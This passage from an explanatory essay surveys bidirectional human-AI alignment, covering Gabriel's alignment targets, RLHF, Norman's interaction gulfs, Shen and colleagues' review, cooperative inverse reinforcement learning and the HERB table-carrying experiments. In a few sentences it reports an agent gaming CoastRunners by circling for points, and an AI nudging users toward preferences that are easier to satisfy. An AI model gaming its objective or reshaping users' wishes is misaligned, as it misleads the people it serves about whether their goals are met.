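# Mutual adaptation between humans and AI, and the specification, process and evaluation parts of alignment

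## Background: one-way alignment and the interaction cycle

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to produce the outcomes people intend, without unwanted side effects. This definition follows *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2023). It leaves open whether those people are the company that builds the system, the person who uses it, or somebody else its actions affect. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, argues that work in machine learning and philosophy too often treats alignment as static and one-directional. This view, one-way alignment, assumes that only the AI adjusts and that human preferences and habits stay fixed.

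Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, gave an early statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He discussed programs that learned checkers well enough to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener also gave a more likely industrial example, in which a bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

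Alignment papers often quote this warning without its middle, where Wiener limits it to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to have the information to stop them. That condition doesn't hold in much ordinary computer use, where a person can look at a result, reject it and ask again. Wiener also expected something of people. One sentence before the warning, he traced the problem to incomplete communication between two parties "essentially foreign to each other", and near the start of the article he asked that human understanding of machines grow in step with their performance.

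### What an AI system could align with

Suppose a student tells her AI assistant at midnight, "Keep me awake until this essay is finished." What she "really wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidate targets for alignment.

| Target | The system does | The student's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | sounds an alarm whenever she nods off, for two days if the essay takes that long |
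| Expressed intentions | what the person means by the request | prompts her for as long as that helps her hand in a decent essay on time |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows she prefers | plays videos, since that is how she has spent every such night this term |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if she were rational and informed | tells her that the deadline has moved to Friday, because she would then go to bed |
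| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | urges sleep, even if she knows about Friday and still wants to work |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | keeps the alarm off, because her roommate has an early shift |

The example is exaggerated. For most requests the six answers are the same, which may be why researchers often use the words interchangeably, as Shen and colleagues complain.

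Gabriel finds fault with each target. An AI agent may follow instructions too literally. One that was rewarded in training for a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel. A system can observe revealed preferences, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. Revealed preferences also include addictions and malice, and they give little information about rare situations such as emergencies. Informed preferences require somebody to correct what the system observes, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm. Interests leave out what people owe to one another, since stealing might be in a person's interest. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could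 accept as fair, but he grants that it is still hard to decide which principles to use and who chooses them.

All six targets are facts about people, or about what they owe each other, that the AI has to discover and then serve. None describes how a person and a system might arrive at a target together. Gabriel recognizes that preferences change. One of his objections to revealed preferences, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people who have had little learn to want less. He uses this as a reason to distrust preferences as a guide, but he does not consider what happens when people adapt to the AI itself.

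### Training on human feedback

In practice developers have leaned on preferences, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes, and a standard way of doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical treatment, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r* and that the choices people make are noisy signs of it:

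$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ beats answer } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the AI model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference version. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this step in the same way. Besides ordinary users, the judges can be annotators, expert raters, other AI systems or automatic checks on whether a task succeeded, all of which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as sources of feedback.

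This method treats the person as a fixed source of the target, because the score in the formula depends only on the prompt and the answer. It has no term for time or for what the judge has learned from earlier answers. If a judge prefers the short answer on Monday, then comes to understand the subject and prefers the long one on Friday, the model treats the change as noise around a single score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that most alignment methods assume preferences are static and "asocial", meaning independent of other people and of social norms. Developers can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, but that only replaces an old snapshot of preferences with a newer one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

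A fixed score is a reasonable approximation for a judge who compares two short answers to a factual question. It is a much worse one for somebody who works with the same system every day for a year, and worse still if the system's answers help change that person's mind.

### The interaction cycle and Norman's two gulfs

The people who compare answers during training are rarely the ones who later use the system, so a good deal of alignment has to happen during use. Terry and colleagues call this interactive alignment. They start from the interaction cycle, a loop that applies to any software. The user provides input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output against the goal and may then repeat the cycle. They consider only one person using one system.

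Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, had a theory of this loop decades before chatbots. It appears in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) and at greater length in *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986). The psychologist Donald Norman began from a mismatch between people's goals, which are psychological, and a machine's controls and states, which are physical. For example, someone running a bath cares about the temperature and the rate of flow, but the two taps control hot water and cold water. To make the bath hotter at the same rate of flow, the bather has to turn both taps, and with two separate spouts it is hard to tell whether the adjustment worked.

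Norman described the mismatch as two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been met. He divided the process of crossing these gulfs into seven stages: establishing a goal, forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions, executing it, perceiving the system's state, interpreting that state and evaluating it against the goal. He added that people skip and repeat stages in practice.

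His worked example is a letter written on a word processor of the time. The writer prints a draft, thinks it looks wrong, and forms the intention "Improve the appearance of the letter". No command does that, so most of the work is translating the intention into something the computer can carry out. The writer decides to use block paragraphs instead of indented ones, which means replacing every ".pp" in the source file with ".sp", using whatever keystrokes the text editor requires. To see whether the letter looks better, the writer then has to format the file and print it again.

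Norman saw only two ways to close a gulf: "move the system closer to the user; move the user closer to the system." Designers do the first when they replace two taps with a single lever that controls temperature in one direction and flow in the other. Users do the second through training and practice. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have already typed "dw". They were wary of this kind of ease because the system gets credit for work the user has done. They also described a deeper adjustment, in which users come to think about the task in the system's terms. This can help if the terms are good, but it can also keep users from ever forming some intentions.

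By the mid-1980s, researchers in this field treated the user as changing too, so the complaint about one-way alignment brings an older idea into AI research. But a word processor of 1986 adapted to its users only when a designer rebuilt it, whereas an AI system can change its behaviour in response to a sentence.

### From choosing an operation to describing an outcome

The interaction cycle also changes when the system is an AI. Users of conventional software choose each operation, such as replacing one string of characters with another, whereas users of an AI system can describe the result they want and let the system work out the operations. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability consultant Nielsen (2023) named this "intent-based outcome specification" and called it the first new way of using computers since people began typing commands and getting a response to each,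 around 1964. His example was a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. He estimated that making the picture in Photoshop would have taken hundreds of commands, while an image generator gave him four versions in seconds.

Terry and colleagues use a smaller request, "Write a TODO app," which will be the running example from here on. A TODO app is a simple program for keeping a list of tasks. A programmer who builds one by hand chooses a language, creates the files, writes the functions that add and delete tasks, and can run the program after each change. A user who types the request to an AI system makes none of those choices and gets back dozens or hundreds of lines of code.

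The four words leave much unspecified, such as whether the app should run in a web browser or on a phone, and whether the list should survive when the user closes the window. The system might first propose a basic app in JavaScript and HTML with buttons to add and delete tasks, giving the user a chance to object, or it might start right away. Either way, something has to determine which software libraries the code uses and how it stores the tasks, and the user may never learn that there was a decision to make. Once the code is written, anyone can click the buttons to see whether they work, but a person who does not program cannot tell from the code whether the app will lose the list next week.

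Describing an outcome spares the user most of the translation that Norman's letter-writer had to do. But the system now makes many of the decisions that users once made to cross the gulf of execution, and the user has no say in them. Norman warned in 1986 that "overautomation" could turn the user into a passive observer with no control over which operations take place or how. Nielsen made a related point about his cowboy example: users can find it harder to correct a result when they don't know how the system produced it. In a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, he argues that the user has become a supervisor, for whom execution takes little effort and evaluation is the bottleneck.

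Nielsen at first doubted that this deserved the name "interaction", since the user states a wish and the result appears. But he disliked the space suits in his own picture and wanted another round. The user's goal can change over further rounds, even within a single session. For example, the user of the TODO app tries the first version, notices that the tasks have no due dates, and realises that due dates are the main thing they want. No reward model or careful reading of the original four words could have inferred that wish with any confidence, because the user formed it by looking at the output.

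Shen and colleagues base their proposal, bidirectional alignment, on mutual adaptation, the idea that people and AI systems each change in response to the other. The proposal combines the familiar task of aligning AI to humans with that of aligning humans to AI, by which they mean helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to these systems.

Terry and colleagues divide alignment during use into three parts, one for each step of the interaction cycle. Specification alignment is agreeing on what the TODO app should be, process alignment is agreeing on how the system will produce it, and evaluation alignment is helping the user check and understand the resulting code.

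## What it means for humans and AI to align with each other

Shen and colleagues' bidirectional alignment combines the familiar aim of aligning AI to humans with that of aligning humans to AI. Aligning humans to AI includes studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt and helping them adapt. The "humans" in the definition include people who never use an AI system but are affected by one, such as a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Gabriel distinguished six targets for alignment, from which Shen and colleagues choose values. They mean values in the plural because different groups want different things from AI.

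Shen and colleagues pose two research questions for each direction. For the AI direction, the first is which human values matter and how people specify them, and the second is how developers build those values into a system. People can specify values explicitly by rating answers, writing down principles or saying what they want in conversation. They can also reveal values unintentionally. For example, a user who asks for three layouts of the TODO app and throws two away reveals something about their taste. Where real feedback costs too much, researchers sometimes simulate it with a program. Developers can use the feedback in the training data, in the training method, or in the prompts and tools they give a finished model. They can do this for everyone or for a particular group or person.

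Aligning humans to AI covers how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and how people and society change their behaviour in response to it. The first includes AI literacy courses, explanations of a model's output, decisions about when to trust it, and audits of systems already in use. The second includes working with AI as an assistant, partner or tutor, as well as AI's effects on creativity, privacy, schools and jobs, and the laws governments pass in response. Alignment in this sense is broad, since it includes both a user learning to ask whether the TODO app will save its list and a parliament that regulates AI.

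### The review behind the framework

Shen and colleagues derived these categories from a systematic literature review. They collected 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from leading conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136, and inclusion criteria reduced them further to 411. Thirteen researchers then coded the papers, labelling what each one contributed to the team's questions. The lead author coded all 411 after reading their abstracts and introductions, and the other twelve divided the same papers among themselves, so each paper had two coders. Once the framework was ready, two authors coded every paper against it. They agreed 78% of the time, a figure that does not correct for agreement by chance.

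On the AI side, most of the papers relied on explicit feedback, and few used implicit or simulated feedback. Few let people customise a model while using it, and automatic evaluation was much more common than evaluation involving people. Machine-learning and language researchers mostly collected ratings and rankings and trained models on them, whereas researchers in human-computer interaction collected a wider range of signals, including sketches and locations, and studied them to understand the people who produced them.

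To see which values the papers covered, the team built a list of 69 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and an added category for what people want from AI tools, such as usability. No paper in the sample examined loyalty, ambition, family security or protection of the environment.

On the human side, Shen and colleagues found many studies on explaining particular AI decisions but few on teaching people general skills for using and criticising AI. They also found little on auditing AI for various ethical values, on AI's effects on society, or on collaboration with AI that equals or surpasses the people it works with. Most researchers assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant, but Shen and colleagues already expected this to change.

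The review's selection criteria partly explain these gaps. A paper had to address at least one of six questions to be included. Four were about putting human values into AI, one was about helping people understand and evaluate AI alignment, and one was about interfaces for collaboration. None covered how people's habits, skills or values change, so the team could easily have excluded a study of programmers who forget how to debug. The team also excluded work on physical robots, voice assistants, games, self-driving cars, emotion, and art and design, and considered mainly papers in English.

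Shen and colleagues concede that both their sample and their team lean towards computing, while researchers in psychology, cognitive science and the social study of technology also work on alignment. Their review can show that computing conferences published little on AI's social effects, but researchers in other fields may have studied them. The search also ended about fourteen months after ChatGPT appeared, too soon to find studies of people who had used a chatbot for years.

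### Three challenges

The review ends with three challenges, ordered from near term to long term. Each includes one task for the AI direction and one for the human direction.

The nearest challenge is what Shen and colleagues call the "specification game", the difficulty of stating goals precisely enough that a system can't satisfy them in unintended ways. To align AI with humans, they suggest combining many people's values democratically, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. To align humans with AI, they want interfaces that draw out wishes people find hard to put into words.

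The middle challenge is "dynamic co-evolution". Developers would have to keep updating AI as society changes, perhaps by forecasting how values will develop. People would need ways to check AI's work, including work they could not do themselves. Researchers would track changes in skills, relationships and institutions.

The longest-term challenge, "safeguarding co-adaptation", concerns autonomous systems whose intermediate steps towards a goal may do harm. Developers would break final goals into steps that people can interpret and control, with reliable ways to halt them. People would train in simulations and watch dashboards to spot dangerous strategies and intervene.

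In two of these three pairs, the task listed under "aligning humans to AI" hardly involves people adjusting to AI. An interface that draws out a person's wishes helps the AI adjust to the person, and a dashboard with a stop button gives the person control over the AI. The label seems to mean "the part of alignment research that studies people". That is a reasonable way to organise 411 papers, but it doesn't describe people adapting to AI in the way that AI alignment adapts AI to people.

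### From aligning "to" AI to aligning "with" it

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the same team (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 2024 review to argue that researchers should define "alignment" explicitly and include the changing relationship between people and AI in the definition. The evidence is still the 2024 review. The 2025 abstract adds societal adaptation to the cognitive and behavioural adjustment mentioned in the 2024 abstract, although the earlier framework already included laws and labour markets. The main gaps that *Position* identifies are also broader: long-term interaction design, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding.

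The description of the neglected direction also changed, from aligning humans "to" AI in 2024 to aligning humans "with" AI in 2025. "To" suggests that AI sets a standard people must meet, which is a poor fit when people's tasks include criticising and stopping AI. "With" suggests that the two coordinate. But the same sentence of the 2025 abstract describes adaptation "to rapidly advancing AI technologies", so its explanation of the new phrase still has people adjusting to AI.

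The reciprocal wording has since become standard at the team's events. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, described alignment as an ongoing process in which both sides adapt over time. The workshop received more than 100 submissions, and a session the same spring at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, drew over 100 people. Both figures come from *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for a follow-up workshop at CHI in Barcelona in April 2026. In that proposal, the human part is to "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems".

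### Four changes on the human side

When an AI system is aligned to a person, the person's intention is the standard, and if the two disagree, the system needs correcting. Shen and colleagues also describe a human direction of alignment, which covers at least four different changes. They don't propose a literal reversal of roles, in which a person would need correcting when they fail to produce the outcomes an AI system intends.

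The simplest is coming to understand the AI. Suppose the user of the TODO app learns that the system chooses how to store tasks without asking. The user now has a more accurate picture of what the system does, but not of what it might be said to want. A security tester who knows exactly how to make a chatbot leak passwords understands it very well but is hardly aligned to it. Likewise, an AI system can have an excellent model of a person and use it to swindle them, so knowledge alone does not amount to alignment in either direction.

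Calibrating trust also means matching it to a fact, the system's track record. If its code works nine times out of ten, a user who never tests it trusts it too much, and one who rewrites every line trusts it too little. If an update makes the code worse, a well-calibrated user trusts it less. Shen and colleagues discuss this under "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI", where they describe people needing to adjust their confidence in an AI that is not aligned with humans. In this sense, a person can "align with" a misaligned AI by relying on it less. The standard also depends partly on people's purposes. An app for a hospital's medication list warrants more testing than one for somebody's groceries because its failure would matter more.

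Changing skills and routines comes closer to the reversed relation, because people alter their behaviour to suit the system. The user in the TODO app example may learn to describe the data before the buttons, ask for a plan first, and test after every change. If a prompt fails, the user rewrites it, much as Norman's letter-writer had to learn the text editor's commands. But the goal is still the user's, because they do all this to get the app they want.

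When the system also adjusts, for example by remembering that a user likes to see a plan, "align" has its everyday sense of coordination, as when two people match their steps to carry a sofa. But a user and a system can settle into a smooth routine that still produces poor software. The routine may even lead the user to stop testing, so that their trust in the system becomes less accurate while their skill at using it improves.

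A person could be aligned with an AI system, in the sense that a system is aligned with a person, only if the person's values changed. If people come to want whatever the system tends to deliver, its outputs will match their wishes because the wishes have changed. A test that compares outputs only with people's current wishes would count this as a success. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, class it as a failure because an AI system that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy is exploiting a loophole in its objective.

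Some changes of values are harmless or welcome. The user of the TODO app might learn from the system that blind people can't use certain buttons, and start to care about accessibility. Whether a change is acceptable seems to depend on how it came about and whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and a match between person and system doesn't show either. Shen and colleagues say that using AI alters people's values, but their example is weaker than the claim. They cite a study of AI writing assistance that found changes in how people perceived writing, how they went about it and how well they did.

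Calling all four changes "alignment" obscures the fact that better understanding and better-calibrated trust are nearly always good for the person, while a change in routines or values may or may not be. The label also makes it easy to mistake the fact that people adapt for evidence that they should.

### Neighbouring ideas

Other researchers study mutual adaptation under other names. The terms overlap, and Shen and colleagues use "co-evolution" and "co-adaptation" for two of their challenges. But each term has a different focus.

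| Term | What adapts | To what | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional alignment | AI systems, individuals and society | AI to people's values, people to AI's abilities and faults | open-ended |
| Human-AI coevolution | populations of users, and the algorithms that learn from their choices | users to recommendations, algorithms to the resulting data | successive rounds of retraining |
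| Socioaffective alignment | one user's preferences, judgement and sense of self, and a personalised AI | each other | the length of a relationship |
| Mutual theory of mind | each party's picture of the other | the other's apparent beliefs and intentions | as little as one exchange |
| Co-adaptation in robotics | the behaviour of a person and a robot | a shared task and each other | usually repeated attempts at the task |

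**Human-AI coevolution** is the broadest of these. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) use it for the continuous influence of people and algorithms on each other, and concentrate on recommender systems, which suggest posts, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the retrained recommender shapes their next choices, and the cycle repeats. Pedreschi and colleagues propose tracking this process by measuring something like the variety of products people buy, then again after each round of retraining. This is hard for outsiders because they don't know how often platforms retrain. Only a handful of studies have modelled the whole loop.

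Coevolution describes a process and sets no goal, so it includes disastrous loops as well as good ones. It can also go wrong while every user gets what they asked for. In 2017, navigation apps gave drivers the fast routes they wanted by sending them off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. A theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues discuss points to a related problem for individuals. A recommender that predicted users' tastes with perfect accuracy made their interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness in their choices slowed the process. A closer fit between the system and one user's current preferences would not have helped in either case.

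This line of research has its own community. The *Call for Papers* for the ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution invited work on how people and AI systems interact over extended periods. The workshop on bidirectional alignment was held at the same conference.

**Socioaffective alignment** focuses on one person and one AI system. Kirk and colleagues define it as aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. They contrast it with sociotechnical research, which covers institutions, markets and conflicts between groups. The AI is still what is being aligned, but the user's goals are not fixed, because a relationship with the AI can change both what the user wants and how the user judges whether they are getting it.

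Kirk and colleagues suggest three conditions for people to see their dealings with an AI system as a relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, replacing one side would change the relationship's character, and past exchanges carry over into later ones. In early 2025, when most chatbots started each conversation afresh, Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation and greater autonomy to make such relationships more common.

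They then describe three dilemmas within a single person. An assistant can give a user the help they want now, or hold some back so that the user keeps the skill. It can advise a user whose preferences it has already influenced, which makes it hard to say whether the choice is the user's own. And it can keep a lonely person company in a way that makes it harder for them to return to human company. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that surprisingly few empirical studies have examined how AI affects people's preferences, and that much of what researchers know about people and computers comes from experiments lasting one session. The framework therefore raises good questions about long relationships, but there is little evidence yet to answer them.

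**Mutual theory of mind** concerns what each side believes the other is thinking. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, emotions and other mental states to oneself and others. Shen and colleagues list it among the implicit sources of feedback from which AI systems can infer what people value. The mutual version adds how the person sees the AI, and they cite a 2021 study by Qiaosi Wang and others on how students' language reflects their perception of a virtual teaching assistant. Mutual theory of mind is closest to the first of the four human changes, understanding the AI. Like that change, it doesn't specify what either side does with its knowledge. It also doesn't require the AI to have a mind, since a student can predict a teaching assistant's answers by asking what it "thinks" the question means.

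**Co-adaptation in robotics** is about behaviour. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, surveyed 77 reports on people working with robots and other artificial agents. They found the vocabulary inconsistent, with "co" sometimes meaning "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". In one definition they adopt, from robotics researcher Emma van Zoelen, co-adaptation is a stage of co-learning, in which partners adjust their behaviour to the task and each other, then communicate to keep what works.

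In several of the experiments, a person directs an artificial waiter in a restaurant, and the two have to work out which instruction goes with which action. Mutual adaptation is easier to observe in tasks like this than in a year of chatbot use, because the goal is clear and researchers can watch both partners. However, the four waiter studies were small, with 10 to 37 participants each, and researchers can learn little from them about changes in values, since participants have no reason to revise what they want from a restaurant.

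Kumar and colleagues excluded studies of AI and society as a whole, which they call coevolution, and most work on making art with generative AI. Shen and colleagues excluded physical robots. The robotics and AI literatures therefore developed largely separately, and findings about a person and a robot may not apply to a person and a chatbot. But robotics researchers have had to state exactly what each partner knows and how it changes. In a 2016 study, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues did this for a person and a robot carrying a table together, and tested their model with 69 participants. *Co-Alignment* (2025) brings a similar approach to AI under the name Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, in which both partners adjust their internal representations as well as their behaviour.

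## Formal models in which both sides adapt

To model mutual adaptation formally, researchers have to specify what each partner can change and what stays fixed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person changes how they act so that a robot can learn what they want. In Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues' model of human-robot teamwork, a person may give up their own way of doing a task and follow the robot's. In Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, two neural networks, one standing in for a person, adjust to each other and develop a shared code. In all three models, the human partner can change how they pursue a goal, but the goal stays fixed.

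### Teaching a robot what to want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents this as a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for that person, and it usually assumes the person is doing the task as well as possible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected that doing a task well is often a poor way to teach it. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate.

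They proposed treating alignment as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states the world can be in, and the two *A*s are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot. *T* gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. *Θ* is the set of things the human might want, *θ* is the one the human does want, and the reward function *R* scores what happens according to *θ*. *P*₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of *θ*, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The human sees *θ* at the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both players receive the same reward at every step, which gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to make that easy to learn.

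One example is a small office-supplies business run by a human and a robot. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple 1 − *θ*, and the robot begins by treating every *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If they maximise only the value of their own turn, they make two staples. A robot that expects this concludes that *θ* is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the same robot concludes that they value the two equally, since someone maximising their own turn would do so only then.

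| Human makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of *θ* | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Teaching the robot by making one of each always yields 51 in total, while making staples throughout yields 92(1 − *θ*). Teaching therefore gives a higher total when *θ* is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when *θ* is exactly 0.5.

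Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate a task in whatever way teaches it fastest. They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A program playing an expert human went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. A program that chose an informative route did better on every measure.

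Both players in that simulation were software. The theory finds the best pair of strategies by assuming that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Real users may teach or just do the task, and a robot can be wrong about which they are doing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a teaching human paired with a robot that expects no teaching does at least as well as a non-teaching human paired with a robot that expects teaching. The teacher's behaviour is the best reply to the robot that expects no teaching, so that pair does at least as well as the same robot with a human who doesn't teach. That robot is in turn the best reply to a human who doesn't teach, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching can't improve the result.

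For years researchers had solved games of this kind only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player knows which house to build, and the assistant has to infer it from the player's moves. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, the assistant lowered the rest. A program that imitated human players completed 71% of a house alone, using 200 building actions. With the assistant, it completed 80% and used 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

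But to make this work, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of the player. The simulated player's choices depended on the plan and the current state of the building, not on anything it had learned about the assistant. The scalable version of the game therefore leaves out most of the human adaptation that made the original interesting.

Every version also keeps *θ* constant and assumes that the human knows it. The user of the TODO app did not know *θ* when the game began, and discovered that due dates are what matters only on seeing the app's first version. A robot in this model can ask good questions about what a person wants, but it cannot represent a person who is still finding out.

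### Following the robot's lead

In the office-supplies game, the human has all the private information. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a case where the robot has useful information. A person and a robot called HERB have to carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view of the doorway. Someone who has never worked with HERB may prefer that it face the other way. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

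In their model, a mode is a way of doing the task. When the person and the robot are following different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability *α* and otherwise keeps their own. *α* is the person's adaptability, and it ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always does. They also include a small chance of a random action, and assume that people respond only to the last few steps because nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything that has happened.

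The robot does not know *α* when it meets a new partner. It considers five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and keeps a probability *b*(*α*) for each. After every human action *a* in situation *s* it revises them. Leaving out the parts that keep track of the table, the update is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\alpha) \propto P(a \mid s, \alpha)\, b(\alpha)$$

Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 20% to each value of *α*. The person and the robot then disagree, and the person keeps to their own direction, which has probability 1 − *α*. The robot's probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and its average estimate of *α* drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person had switched, the new probabilities would be in the opposite order.

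The robot then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under these probabilities. In the table task, it starts by turning towards its preferred position, which also shows how the person reacts, and it gives way once it is confident that the person won't. Two simpler designs are extreme cases of this one. A robot that assumed everyone's *α* was 0 would always comply, which is one-way adaptation, and a robot that assumed it was 1 would never give way. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the same model to tasks in which a person steers a robot that can also act by itself.

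#### The table-carrying experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The instructions made the worse position look closer, to encourage people to choose it, and the team excluded anyone who preferred the robot's position from the start. The remaining 69 people were split across three conditions. In the fixed condition, HERB never gave way, so participants had to adapt to finish. In the cross-training condition, the person and the robot swapped roles for a round so that HERB could learn the person's preference. In the mutual-adaptation condition, HERB used the model.

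With the mutually adapting robot, 57% of participants ended up using the better position, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Participants also found the adapting robot more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it. They rated it no worse than the cross-trained robot on trustworthiness, the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration.

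The gap between 57% and 26% is less surprising given that a cross-trained robot has learned to do what its partner likes, so the partner has little reason to change. The more informative result is that a robot can push for its own strategy for a while without people trusting it less than a robot that simply learns their preference.

In a pilot with 30 people, the team assumed that participants looked back only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot then kept switching back and forth, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person returned to their original choice, which the robot had just adopted, the robot interpreted this as adaptability. Assuming that participants looked back three steps fixed the problem.

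Two further experiments gave the model less support. In the first, 43 people did the table task in two parts. Those who refused to adapt in the first part trusted the robot more after it gave way to them. The team had expected this trust to make them more flexible, but only 13% of them switched methods in the second part. They had also become more confident that their own method worked.

In the second, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who had refused to give way over the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, but only half of those who had given way did so again. One participant wrote, "I knew from the table-turning task that HERB would eventually figure it out". People were judging the robot's adaptability just as the robot was estimating theirs. The model cannot represent this, because it treats *α* as a fixed trait of the person during a task.

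The hallway task also shows that people may follow a robot that has no good reason for its preference. The researchers asked each participant which side they preferred, then programmed HERB to favour the side that would put it in their way. In a separate test with 65 people, 48% moved over, close to the 57% who adapted in the table task, where the robot did have a good reason. A robot that uses this model will lead people towards whatever strategy its designers have scored highest, and people's willingness to follow is little evidence that the score is right.

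### Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment

Li and Song's Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (2025), or BiCA, is more ambitious, because it trains both partners at once. An AI policy and a second policy standing in for a human navigate an 8 by 8 grid together, communicating through a small set of symbols. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In outline, training tries to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

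$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A(\text{KL}_A - \tau_A) + \lambda_H(\text{KL}_H - \tau_H) + \beta L_{\text{code}} + \mu L_{\text{gap}} + \kappa L_{\text{teach}}$$

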